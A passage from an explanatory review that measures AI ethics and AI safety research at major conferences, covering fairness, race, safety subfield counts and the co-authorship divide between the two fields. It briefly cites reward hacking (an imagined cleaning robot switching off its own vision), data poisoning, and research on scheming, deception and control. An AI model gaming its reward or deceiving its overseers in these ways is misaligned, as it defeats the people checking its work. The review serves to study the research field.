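Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020 to 2025, 1,778 (42%) are on fairness. About half of these (883) are on allocative fairness, such as who gets a loan, a job or hospital treatment. Another 690 are on social bias in how systems represent groups, such as stereotypes in generated text. The remaining 205 are on systems that work less well for some people than for others, like the programs in *Gender Shades*. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout the period, so it has grown roughly in step with the conferences.

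Stanford HAI's figures are less steady, with 150 papers on fairness and bias in 2021, 169 in 2022, 212 in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 462 in 2025. Dividing by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences gives a share of about 2.5% in each of the first three years, then 3.5% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025. It is unclear why the number nearly doubled in 2024, but AAAI may account for some of the increase, since responsible AI in general peaked there that year. Fairness has kept its share of conference papers, even though safety has grown much faster.

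Fairness does not dominate ethics research everywhere. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, which, like fairness, translates well into mathematics. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES cover a wider range of topics, including governance, accountability and the participation of affected people.

### Papers about nobody in particular

Fairness has 1,778 papers, but parts of the topic remain little studied. Lenders and Oloo examined 1,570 papers published up to 2023 and found that most were about fairness in general. In 2023 only 28% focused on a particular field of use, such as health or employment, up from 12% in 2016. About 10% focused on a particular group of people, up from 2–6% in 2017–2019. They found eight papers on disability over fifteen years. Classification was the subject of 64% of papers in 2018 and 46% in 2023, and only 13 papers dealt with generative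 AI.

Lenders and Oloo did not count a paper that tested a new method on the COMPAS data as a paper on criminal justice unless the researchers went further, for instance by consulting experts or considering the relevant law. That seems right, since many such papers could just as well have used data on loan applicants. But they left the phrase "bias in machine learning" out of their search because "bias" also has a purely statistical meaning, so they may have missed a good deal of work on stereotypes in language models.

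Few papers are specific to one group, and disability shows why this matters even though a general method could, in principle, protect any group. Lenders and Oloo describe research on automated hiring which points out that a person with poor sight may need more time for an online test, that someone who has been seriously ill may have a gap in their CV, and that software for scoring video interviews may fail an applicant with a speech impairment. A program could hire disabled and non-disabled applicants at identical rates and still reject everyone with a speech impairment. Checking for demographic parity between the two groups would not reveal this, and neither would a better algorithm for enforcing parity, so somebody has to know about the problem with the video software.

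*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane et al., 2022), an older and closer reading, found much the same at FAccT and AIES, where one would least expect it. The team read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers from the conferences' first four years, 2018 to 2021. They asked whether each paper dealt with a real application or real people, how seriously it treated unequal harm, and whether it named those harmed. Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.9 on all three questions.

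About half of the papers (272) were concrete in this sense. On unequal harm, 213 papers (40%) did not mention any effect of AI on people or groups, and 164 (31%) mentioned unequal effects only weakly. Another 88 discussed them at some length, and 47 (9%) made them the main subject. The annotators judged the remaining few "inadequate", meaning naive or even likely to do harm. Among papers that named the people affected, 102 mentioned race, 89 mentioned gender and five mentioned disability.

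The share of papers that mentioned no effect on anyone fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. The whole decline came from a drop at AIES, from 70% to 34%, and from FAccT making up more of the total. At FAccT, the share rose from 2 of 16 papers (12.5%) to 18 of 81 (22%).

These numbers are a slightly unfair measure of fairness research, because both conferences cover all of AI ethics. A paper on hypothetical superintelligence, for example, would count as not discussing unequal harm, even though it never set out to. The annotators also think that work on power and historical oppression is the most promising kind, and their scale scores it higher. Still, 9% is low for two AI ethics conferences.

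Birhane and colleagues then looked at how the papers used the COMPAS case, one of the most frequent references in the set. Many mentioned ProPublica's investigation briefly, or used the dataset to show that a new method produced fairer scores. Most of these did not discuss what it means to "reoffend" where the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Exceptions included a 2021 paper by Fogliato and colleagues on racial bias in the arrest records.

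### Where the research on race appears

Race was at the centre of both cases that made the field famous, but Silva and Oduro found only 254 papers from 2020 to 2025 in which race is a central or substantial topic. These make up at most one in seven fairness papers. The yearly number rose from 17 to 69 but stayed between 5% and 7% of ethics research. In 2025, 37 of the papers studied language models or other generative systems, compared with one in 2020.

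Of the 254 papers, 139 (55%) appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, including 79 at FAccT. The language conferences published 85. The four large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) published the other 30, although they accepted more than three-quarters of all the papers in the study.

Silva and Oduro compare the 55% with the three ethics conferences' 2.5% share of all papers. This comparison overstates the concentration, because most of the other 97.5% is about topics such as faster training, where nobody would expect race to come up. A better comparison is with ethics papers, about 34% of which appeared at the same three conferences. Research on race is therefore more concentrated there than ethics research in general, but by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 22.

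More than half of the 254 papers (137) refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which. Across all the ethics papers, 77 name Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro treat this as a minimum because their model missed abstracts that used phrases like "dark-skinned patients". These figures also miss papers that test a method on several groups but report the results for Black patients only in the body of the paper, and there may be quite a few of them. The 254 exclude nearly 200 papers that mentioned race only as a column in a dataset.

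### The case for the formulas

Critics object to the effects of "debiasing" datasets as well as to the shortage of papers on particular groups. Birhane and colleagues argue that debiasing can create the impression that the problem is solved, which reduces the pressure on anyone who might deal with its causes. On this view, a fairer risk score helps keep a punitive justice system going and draws attention away from questions such as how to help people after prison.

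Theorists have a good answer to part of this, because mathematical work has produced some of the sharpest criticism of simple fairness rules. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), a report from a workshop of theorists, points out that theorists showed that rules about group averages are easy to abuse and that insisting on them can do additional harm. For example, Hardt and colleagues note that a lender could pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other and still satisfy demographic parity. Theorists have since proposed definitions that protect individuals, or many overlapping groups at once. Without the arithmetic of false positives, people might still be asking for a version of COMPAS that satisfied both ProPublica and the company.

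Tests that need only predictions and outcomes also have a practical advantage. The public often cannot see how a score works or what data went into it, and these tests may then be the only ones available.

The formulas use the recorded outcome as given. In the example above, 50 people in one group and 20 in the other were "qualified", and the rest of the calculation followed from those numbers. Hardt and colleagues write that a perfect predictor of loan defaults "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it matches what actually happens. That is reasonable if the outcome fairly measures what people care about. Rearrest is a doubtful measure of crime if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A score that predicted rearrest perfectly would then satisfy equalized odds while reproducing the bias of the police. Statistics of this kind cannot show whether the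 outcome is a fair measure. Hardt and colleagues prove a closely related result, that two situations most people would judge differently can produce exactly the same predictions, outcomes and group sizes.

So the two kinds of work depend on each other, and studies occasionally combine them. Lenders and Oloo describe one in which computer scientists, economists, lawyers and staff of the US government's Office of Tax Analysis used real tax records to find out whether audit rates differed between Black and other taxpayers. The records did not include race, so the team had to estimate it. They also looked for affordable ways for the office to reduce the racial gap.

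Studies like that take time and partners that most laboratories lack. Fahimi and colleagues heard from researchers who had planned to test their systems with real users but ran out of time. One tested his on colleagues instead. A professor in the Netherlands sent his doctoral students to do "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations, but they stayed only a few days and had no formal training in ethnography.

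## Alignment and AI safety

Unlike fairness research, which came into computer science from older fields such as educational testing, AI safety did not grow out of an older discipline. It began mostly at non-profit organisations and on internet forums, and for years little of it appeared at the big conferences. The tracker of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR lists nine safety papers for 2019 and 999 for 2026, although the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS.

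### Origins outside universities

Silva and Oduro, summarising research by Ahmed and colleagues, describe a close-knit AI safety community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and canon and a shared concern with catastrophe. One of its early online forums was the Agent Foundations Forum, which dates from around 2015. The Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's website.

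Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mapped the field's papers and forum posts and found that its oldest part is conceptual work on what alignment means. More conventional publishing picked up later. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked increase from 2015, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving machines human values, dates the start of serious publishing to about the same time.

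Much of the early public discussion was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which critics found too speculative. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine-learning researchers another way in. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Instead they described five problems that were ready for experiments, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

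- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers but not stray phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

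*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns a vague worry about side effects into a problem researchers can work on. Suppose designers want to stop a robot from knocking over a vase as it crosses a room. They could penalise it for any difference between the room's present state and its state at the start, but then the robot would also have a reason to stop anyone else from moving anything. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This fixes the first problem, but standing still can itself be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Or they could penalise the robot for gaining influence. However, one existing measure of influence counts a button that cuts power to a million homes as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

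Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that none of these ideas worked as written. But each failure suggested a next step that a doctoral student could write a paper about, much as the fairness criteria suggested papers on discrimination.

### The rise at the conferences

The tracker's yearly figures stay very low for several years after *Concrete Problems*.

| Year | Safety's share | Number on safety | All papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
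|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370. The share has since kept rising by about two percentage points a year, so the faster growth that began in 2024 had not slowed much by 2026.

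### What changed between 2023 and 2024

In 2023, prominent people began to warn about AI in public. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that he considered bias and discrimination a less serious threat than machines much smarter than people. Silva and Oduro note that the rise in safety papers fits accounts that date the topic's institutional breakthrough to 2023.

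The other obvious possible cause of the growth is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals gave researchers from quite different specialities the same thing to study. Part of the growth may also be older work under a new name.

The dates do not help much in choosing between warnings and chatbots. Researchers submit papers to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, to ICML in the winter and to NeurIPS in May, so nearly all the 2024 papers went in between September 2023 and May 2024. By then the warnings were some months old and ChatGPT was about a year old. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers publications of all kinds, reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, a year ahead of the conferences. That is roughly what one would expect if people started new work early in 2023 and put it online before a conference accepted it. (ETO's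 definition of safety is so broad, though, that the two jumps may involve largely different papers.)

The subfields grew at very different rates. Of the 34 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020, 19 tried to understand how models work inside, six were about attacking, testing or constraining models, and six were about agent foundations, a branch of theory. By 2025, papers on understanding models had increased 22-fold, to about 417, and papers on attacking, testing or constraining them had increased well over a hundredfold, to about 770. Agent foundations went from six papers to about eight.

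The release of chatbots explains this pattern better than the warnings do. Researchers who want to trick a model into giving dangerous advice need a model that normally refuses, and there were few of those before ChatGPT. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a chat model that university researchers could download and inspect. The warnings were largely about machines that escape control or help someone build a weapon. If the warnings had directly shaped research, studies of deception and tests for dangerous capabilities should have grown fastest. Both have grown from almost nothing, but they are still tiny.

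Chatbots can't fully explain the growth of safety research either. They also repeat stereotypes and leak private data, yet ethics stayed at 5% to 7% of papers while safety grew rapidly. The warnings may have helped make safety the more attractive way to study the same models, by making the subject respectable and bringing in money. Most of the growth came from outside the original community. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the tracker's makers could check had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019.

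Relabelling is harder to rule out. ETO's prominent clusters of safety research include data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data) and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can study either without thinking about AI escaping control, and they could easily have started calling the same work safety research once the label became fashionable.

Silva and Oduro's two-stage sorting provides rough evidence that the growth in safety papers did not come just from authors adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work. If it had, the second stage should have removed a growing proportion of the papers that passed the first, but the proportion fell. Each year, about 1.5 to 2% of all papers passed the first stage but not the second. The share that passed both rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so the second stage kept at most a quarter of the candidates in 2020 and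 nearly four-fifths in 2025.

Papers with at least some claim to be about safety became three or four times as common between 2020 and 2025, which is less growth than the 13-fold figure suggests. Some researchers who used to mention safety in passing probably now present it as their main purpose, and readers can't tell from an abstract whether the research changed or only its description. A better test would be whether work on the reliability of ordinary systems shrank as safety work grew, but Silva and Oduro do not report yearly figures for reliability work.

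Language models probably determined what the newcomers studied. The warnings and the money more likely affected how many newcomers there were and how many called their work safety research.

### What safety papers are about

Safety research is very uneven inside. The table compares the two counts.

| Subfield | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
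| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | 1 (0.05%) | 3 (0.1%) |

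Interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. The bottom four rows total 28 papers, or 1.3%. "Control" here means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and "biorisk" is mainly the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Silva and Oduro point out that the field uses these risks to make its case to the public.

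In the tracker, which includes 2026, the top three subfields account for 60% and the bottom four for 4.3%. The tracker also classifies work from the early years differently. Its largest subfield from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model), whereas Silva and Oduro put much of that work under reliability.

Some research motivated by concern about catastrophe is also counted in the larger categories, because some labels name dangers and others name methods. A paper that looks inside a model for signs that it is lying could be labeled as deception or interpretability. Scalable oversight matters most if models come to know more than their supervisors, which is the situation the warnings were about. The 1.3% therefore underestimates how much research is motivated by concern about catastrophe, though it may be a fair estimate of how much studies a catastrophic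 danger directly.

Corm, a former trader who was new to the field, thinks the large categories are part of the problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how Corm built a database of safety papers with the help of an AI model and came away discouraged. Corm thinks language models are so complex and interesting that there are practically endless novel papers to write about them, and that most people who write such papers are trying to build an academic reputation rather than prevent a disaster. Corm gives no measurements for this claim, but it may help explain how interpretability could grow so large without anyone deciding that it was the most urgent subject.

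### Preprints, company reports and forum posts

The small number of papers on catastrophic dangers could mean that few people work on them, or that those people publish elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared only as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, so a count of conference papers would leave it out. It has about 5,000 citations, according to a comment on *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in AI safety.

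Kirchner and colleagues provide the best evidence on forum posts. They collected 2,138 items from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints, and grouped them by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Applied work, such as training methods for language models, tended to appear as preprints, and theory and governance on the forum. The largest of the five groups was conceptual foundations, with 988 items, or about three in ten. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, the closest category is agent foundations, with 37 papers in six years, or 1.7% of safety research.

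A forum post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and a few people wrote a disproportionate number of the theoretical posts, but the difference is still very large. It also fits a 2022 survey, described in *Unintentional AI safety research*, in which about half of the researchers who responded called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

The *TAI safety bibliographic database* can be used to check the tracker's paper counts for its early years. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The database, which its compilers built largely to help donors compare organisations, has 92 technical papers from 2019, ten times as many as the tracker. It also misses some research, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, had by then stopped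 publishing its work by default.

The tenfold difference comes partly from where people published and partly from how the compilers defined safety. They defined it by motive, leaving out any paper that someone would probably have written without concern about transformative AI. One researcher complained that this excluded a widely cited study of how well image-recognition programs cope with distorted pictures, while similar papers got in because they came from DeepMind. The compilers agreed that the list was inconsistent, but said they would rather drop most of the DeepMind papers than add the others.

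More recent figures point the same way, though less precisely. Corm started from about 350 safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the AI model to keep those clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers from 2020 onwards. Even if these include all 2,319 papers that the tracker lists for those years, more than 1,600 are not in the tracker. Some of those 1,600 will have appeared at other conferences or in journals, so the figure is not an estimate of unpublished work. Forum posts are under-represented because Corm found papers through citations.

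MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, according to another comment on *What holds AI safety together?*. The tracker lists MATS as the main organisation behind 48 conference papers. MATS must have contributed to more conference papers than that, since each paper has only one main organisation, but many of the 185 have probably not appeared at these three conferences.

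The scarcity of conference papers on theory mostly reflects where theorists publish. There is less evidence that this explains the scarcity of papers on deception and dangerous capabilities, and nobody seems to have counted the papers and reports on these subjects published elsewhere. There are good reasons to expect a fair number. AI companies have published frameworks that require them to act if a model becomes too capable in areas such as biological weapons or hacking, so they have to run the tests themselves, often before anyone outside can use the model. They can publish the results in a company report or a preprint. Silva and Oduro cite one of the best-known papers of this kind, Phuong and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), as a preprint. Publishing the details of work on biological weapons could also be dangerous.

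But research that appears elsewhere doesn't fully replace conference papers. A company's report on its own model doesn't go through independent review, and a doctoral student whose department rewards conference papers gets little credit for a forum post. The 1.3% is a poor measure of how much work on catastrophic dangers exists overall, but it is probably not far off for the work that academic researchers do and get credit for, even if the right figure is nearer the tracker's 4%.

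Governance looks more like real neglect. In 2020 Juric and colleagues found a "severe lack" of research into concrete AI policies. Six years later, only 26 of the tracker's safety papers, about one in ninety, are on policy and governance. Part of the explanation is again that such work appears on forums and, no doubt, in policy journals. Conferences that judge papers mainly as computer science were also never likely to publish much of it.

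### New places to publish

AAAI held a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference, with its own issue of the proceedings, and repeated it in 2026. In the call for papers, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Suggested topics included governance, the control of superintelligent systems, and ways for affected communities to help choose the values that AI systems follow.

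The track also had its own review criteria, which required reviewers to judge whether a paper addressed a central alignment problem and engaged with the existing alignment literature. Reviewers could also credit a new perspective or analysis when a paper offered no new method. This matters for subjects unfamiliar to ordinary reviewers, because a paper on governance no longer has to compete with one on image recognition. Authors had to choose between this track and the main one and could not transfer their papers afterwards.

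The criteria seem to have made a difference to the 2026 programme. In one session, according to AAAI's *AIA track oral talks* (2025), researchers presented a collection of flawed arguments that can be used to test oversight methods, a design for reporting harms from general-purpose AI, and a paper on whether regulators could detect developers who split up their computing to avoid scrutiny. The last two would be unusual at a machine-learning conference.

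AAAI (2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of the 2026 conference, about 23,000 of which passed checks for compliance with the rules. Its proceedings give no such figure for the alignment track. The paper numbers in the schedule of talks run to at least 696, so if AAAI numbered submissions in order, the track received about 700 or more. That would equal only 2.4% of the main track's submissions, but many alignment papers presumably went to the main track too. Silva and Oduro describe their count as restricted to main tracks, so it could miss papers in the alignment track. AAAI is running the track again for its 2027 conference, with decisions scheduled for 30 November 2026 (*Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*).

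The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has founded a separate conference. The proceedings of its second meeting, published by AAAI Press and dated July 2026, contain 58 items, far fewer than the 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML. They cover a wide range of subjects, including which tasks people would like robots to take over and a method for protecting privacy in language models. Roytburg and Miller also published their study there.

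## Whether safety research has displaced ethics research

In 2020, the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted about nine ethics papers for every safety paper. In 2025, they accepted slightly more safety papers than ethics papers. Some ethics researchers see this shift as part of a wider pattern in which talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Some people who worry about catastrophe think the attention to present harms has been the distraction.

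### Two charges of distraction

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. ("Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.) They complained that the letter addressed none of the existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement needed now.

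Timnit Gebru made the argument at greater length in a 2024 paper with Émile Torres, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the race to build AGI diverts resources and attention from more useful research and lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while making unsafe products. Most of this criticism is of building AGI rather than of safety research, so it could be right even if safety research has never taken funding from ethics research.

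Silva and Oduro describe a more specific way in which safety could crowd out ethics. Racial discrimination does not trigger action under most of the frameworks in which AI companies commit to act on certain risks, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks influence which tests people build, and that the tests influence which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but their count measures only papers, not the earlier steps.

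The opposite charge is that ethics researchers and their supporters have neglected the largest risks. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". The philosopher Huw Price makes a more careful case in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has very roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats that as an upper limit on the risk people should accept for the whole species. In 2023 the editors of Nature had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". By Price's rule, they would have needed to be almost certain that the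 danger was unreal, which they could not have been.

One might object that this rule gives anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome a claim on everyone's time, however unlikely that outcome is. Price answers that the probabilities people discuss for AI are far from tiny. That is a good reason for some people to study catastrophic risks, but it doesn't settle how many should, or what they should give up to do it.

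There is also little sign that ethics research kept people from studying catastrophic risks. Of the 6,946 papers the ten conferences accepted in 2020, 34 were on safety and 318 on ethics. The other 6,594 were on neither, and the researchers who wrote them could also have studied safety.

Price wants people to study both kinds of risk together. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions about technology now may limit later choices. If that is right, growth in one field could help the other.

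### What happened to ethics papers

The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 of 20,160 papers in 2025, and their share also rose. Safety papers multiplied over the same period, so safety research has not simply pushed ethics research out.

| Share of accepted papers | 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, all ten conferences | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Ethics, all ten conferences | 4.6% | about 7% | 6.0% |
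| Ethics, mainstream conferences only | about 3% | about 5% | 4.2% |
| Neither, all ten conferences | 94.9% | about 90% | 87.6% |

The approximate figures are estimates worked out from the totals and percentages that Silva and Oduro published.

Over the whole period, the shares of papers on safety and on ethics both grew, while the share on neither subject fell. Ethics papers also became less concentrated in the three ethics conferences, which published 40% of them in 2020–2022 and 32% in 2023–2025.

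Ethics does worse in the last two columns. At the mainstream conferences, its share fell to 4.2% in 2025, when safety had 6.4%. Across all ten conferences, safety gained about 3.5 percentage points between 2023–2024 and 2025, while ethics lost about one. Safety may be starting to displace ethics, or ethics may be returning to its usual level, since 4.2% is close to its average at the mainstream conferences from 2021 to 2024.

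The rise over five years and the recent fall do not show what would have happened if safety research had stayed small. Chatbots gave ethics researchers much new material, so ethics might have grown much faster without competition from safety. If a quarter of the safety papers of 2025 would otherwise have been ethics papers, ethics would have had about 1,530 papers, or 7.6%. The count does not rule this out.

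Interest in safety could also have increased ethics research. Public warnings about AI may have made its social effects a more respectable subject, which would partly explain some of the 1,213 ethics papers. The fall in 2025 may also have had another cause. Silva and Oduro mention political attacks on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, and funders can move grants for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

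A better test would count how many researchers who wrote about ethics in 2021 were writing about safety by 2025. A large number would be fairly direct evidence of displacement. The count would still miss students who would once have gone into ethics but now start in safety, and they may well matter more.

### Who writes papers with whom

The closest thing to a test of whether safety research has displaced ethics research is Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authorship. They scored each of their 6,442 papers by how many of its keywords came from their safety list and how many from their ethics list. They counted papers with keywords from only one list as purely safety or purely ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers combined. They then kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper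 together.

In this co-authorship network, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same camp. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were within safety, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were within ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the camps is included in both camps' figures but counted only once in the total. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about 51% of links would have been within a camp.

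The separation is real, but two features of the method probably exaggerate it. The first is the treatment of people with a mixed record, who made up just over half of the authors (2,328 of 4,564). The three percentages fit together exactly if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one camp or left them out of this calculation. Either way, the headline figure doesn't count them as a separate group.

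The method is also somewhat circular. Writing a paper together links two authors, and the same paper helps decide which camp each belongs to. Two students who have published only with each other will always land in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random, but neither comparison removes this problem. Most people write papers with colleagues who work on the same thing, so it would also help to know the figure for two subjects that are not considered rivals, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

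The abstract of Roytburg and Miller's article attributes more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research to 5% of papers, but the underlying results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most links appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among researchers, the figure was 86.4%. The concentration therefore mostly reflects a few very well-connected people who hold the whole network together, and the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage points.

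The distances between researchers show a clearer gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But even fewer ethics–ethics pairs were that close (15.0%), so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between the camps was too small to distinguish from chance.

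These findings combine the years 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether anyone moved from one field to the other. Sorting the mixed authors' papers by date would be a first step toward finding out. Some of these authors may have left ethics for safety, while others may just write abstracts that contain both "testing" and "transparency".

### What the two fields write about each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether ethics and safety researchers who never work together still read and answer each other, using a collection of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences with a long record, so the 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, came from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

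A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how far the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields, and "integration" measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations of high and low scores, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes of engagement.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
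|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 |

Papers in the "compartmentalised coexistence" category present the concerns of safety and ethics side by side without addressing the disagreements between the two fields. "Critical bridging" papers address these disagreements and work on a problem that both fields share. "Radical confrontation" papers reject the other field's perspective, for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume systems that work much better than the ones in use.

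Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers with an available text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, which seems too strong for what they measured. A paper on fairer credit scoring will usually get a low score because it doesn't mention loss of control, which it has no reason to discuss. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field at least once, mostly in passing.

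The scores for individual papers are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers, they agreed only modestly with the model (Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. This made the check weaker than if they had kept their first scores. Still, scoring errors are unlikely to be large enough to bring the 95% figure below half.

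The small number of confrontational papers is interesting in its own right. Only 32 papers in the whole collection reject the other field's approach, and 26 of them are on the ethics side. Anyone who knew the dispute only from open letters and interviews would expect far more. (The collection leaves out social media and the online forums where safety researchers argue, and those may be less polite.)

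### Problems that both fields work on

The argument that safety and ethics research support each other depends on the two fields sharing problems, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many that they share. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations for the people a decision affects, such as someone refused a loan, while safety researchers want to understand, monitor and control the model itself. Both groups complain that benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, and both look for ways to learn what people value and build it into a system.

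Safety and ethics research meet most directly on questions about values. About 31% of the critical-bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning what people want, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. Typically, researchers take a training method from safety and ask whose values it should serve. The two fields hardly meet on more technical subjects. None of the 59 critical-bridging papers is about making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

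Protections designed for one purpose can do damage elsewhere. Silva and Oduro list several studies which found that filters for removing toxic language from a model's output harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A company that installs a filter to make its chatbot safer may therefore make it less fair, and a researcher who studies only one of these effects will give the company bad advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They would like researchers to map such conflicts systematically and record who bears the harm.

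So far safety research has contributed little to the study of harm to people or social groups. In Silva and Oduro's data, only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11%) mention such harm in their abstracts, and only eight mention race. The figure would be higher if it included abstracts that mention only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. The proportion ranges from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the small group of papers on auditing. It was about the same in 2023–2025 as in 2020–2022, although the field had grown enormously. Safety research could support ethics research, and on questions of value it sometimes does, but its growth did not by itself bring more attention to the people ethics researchers worry about.

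### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public

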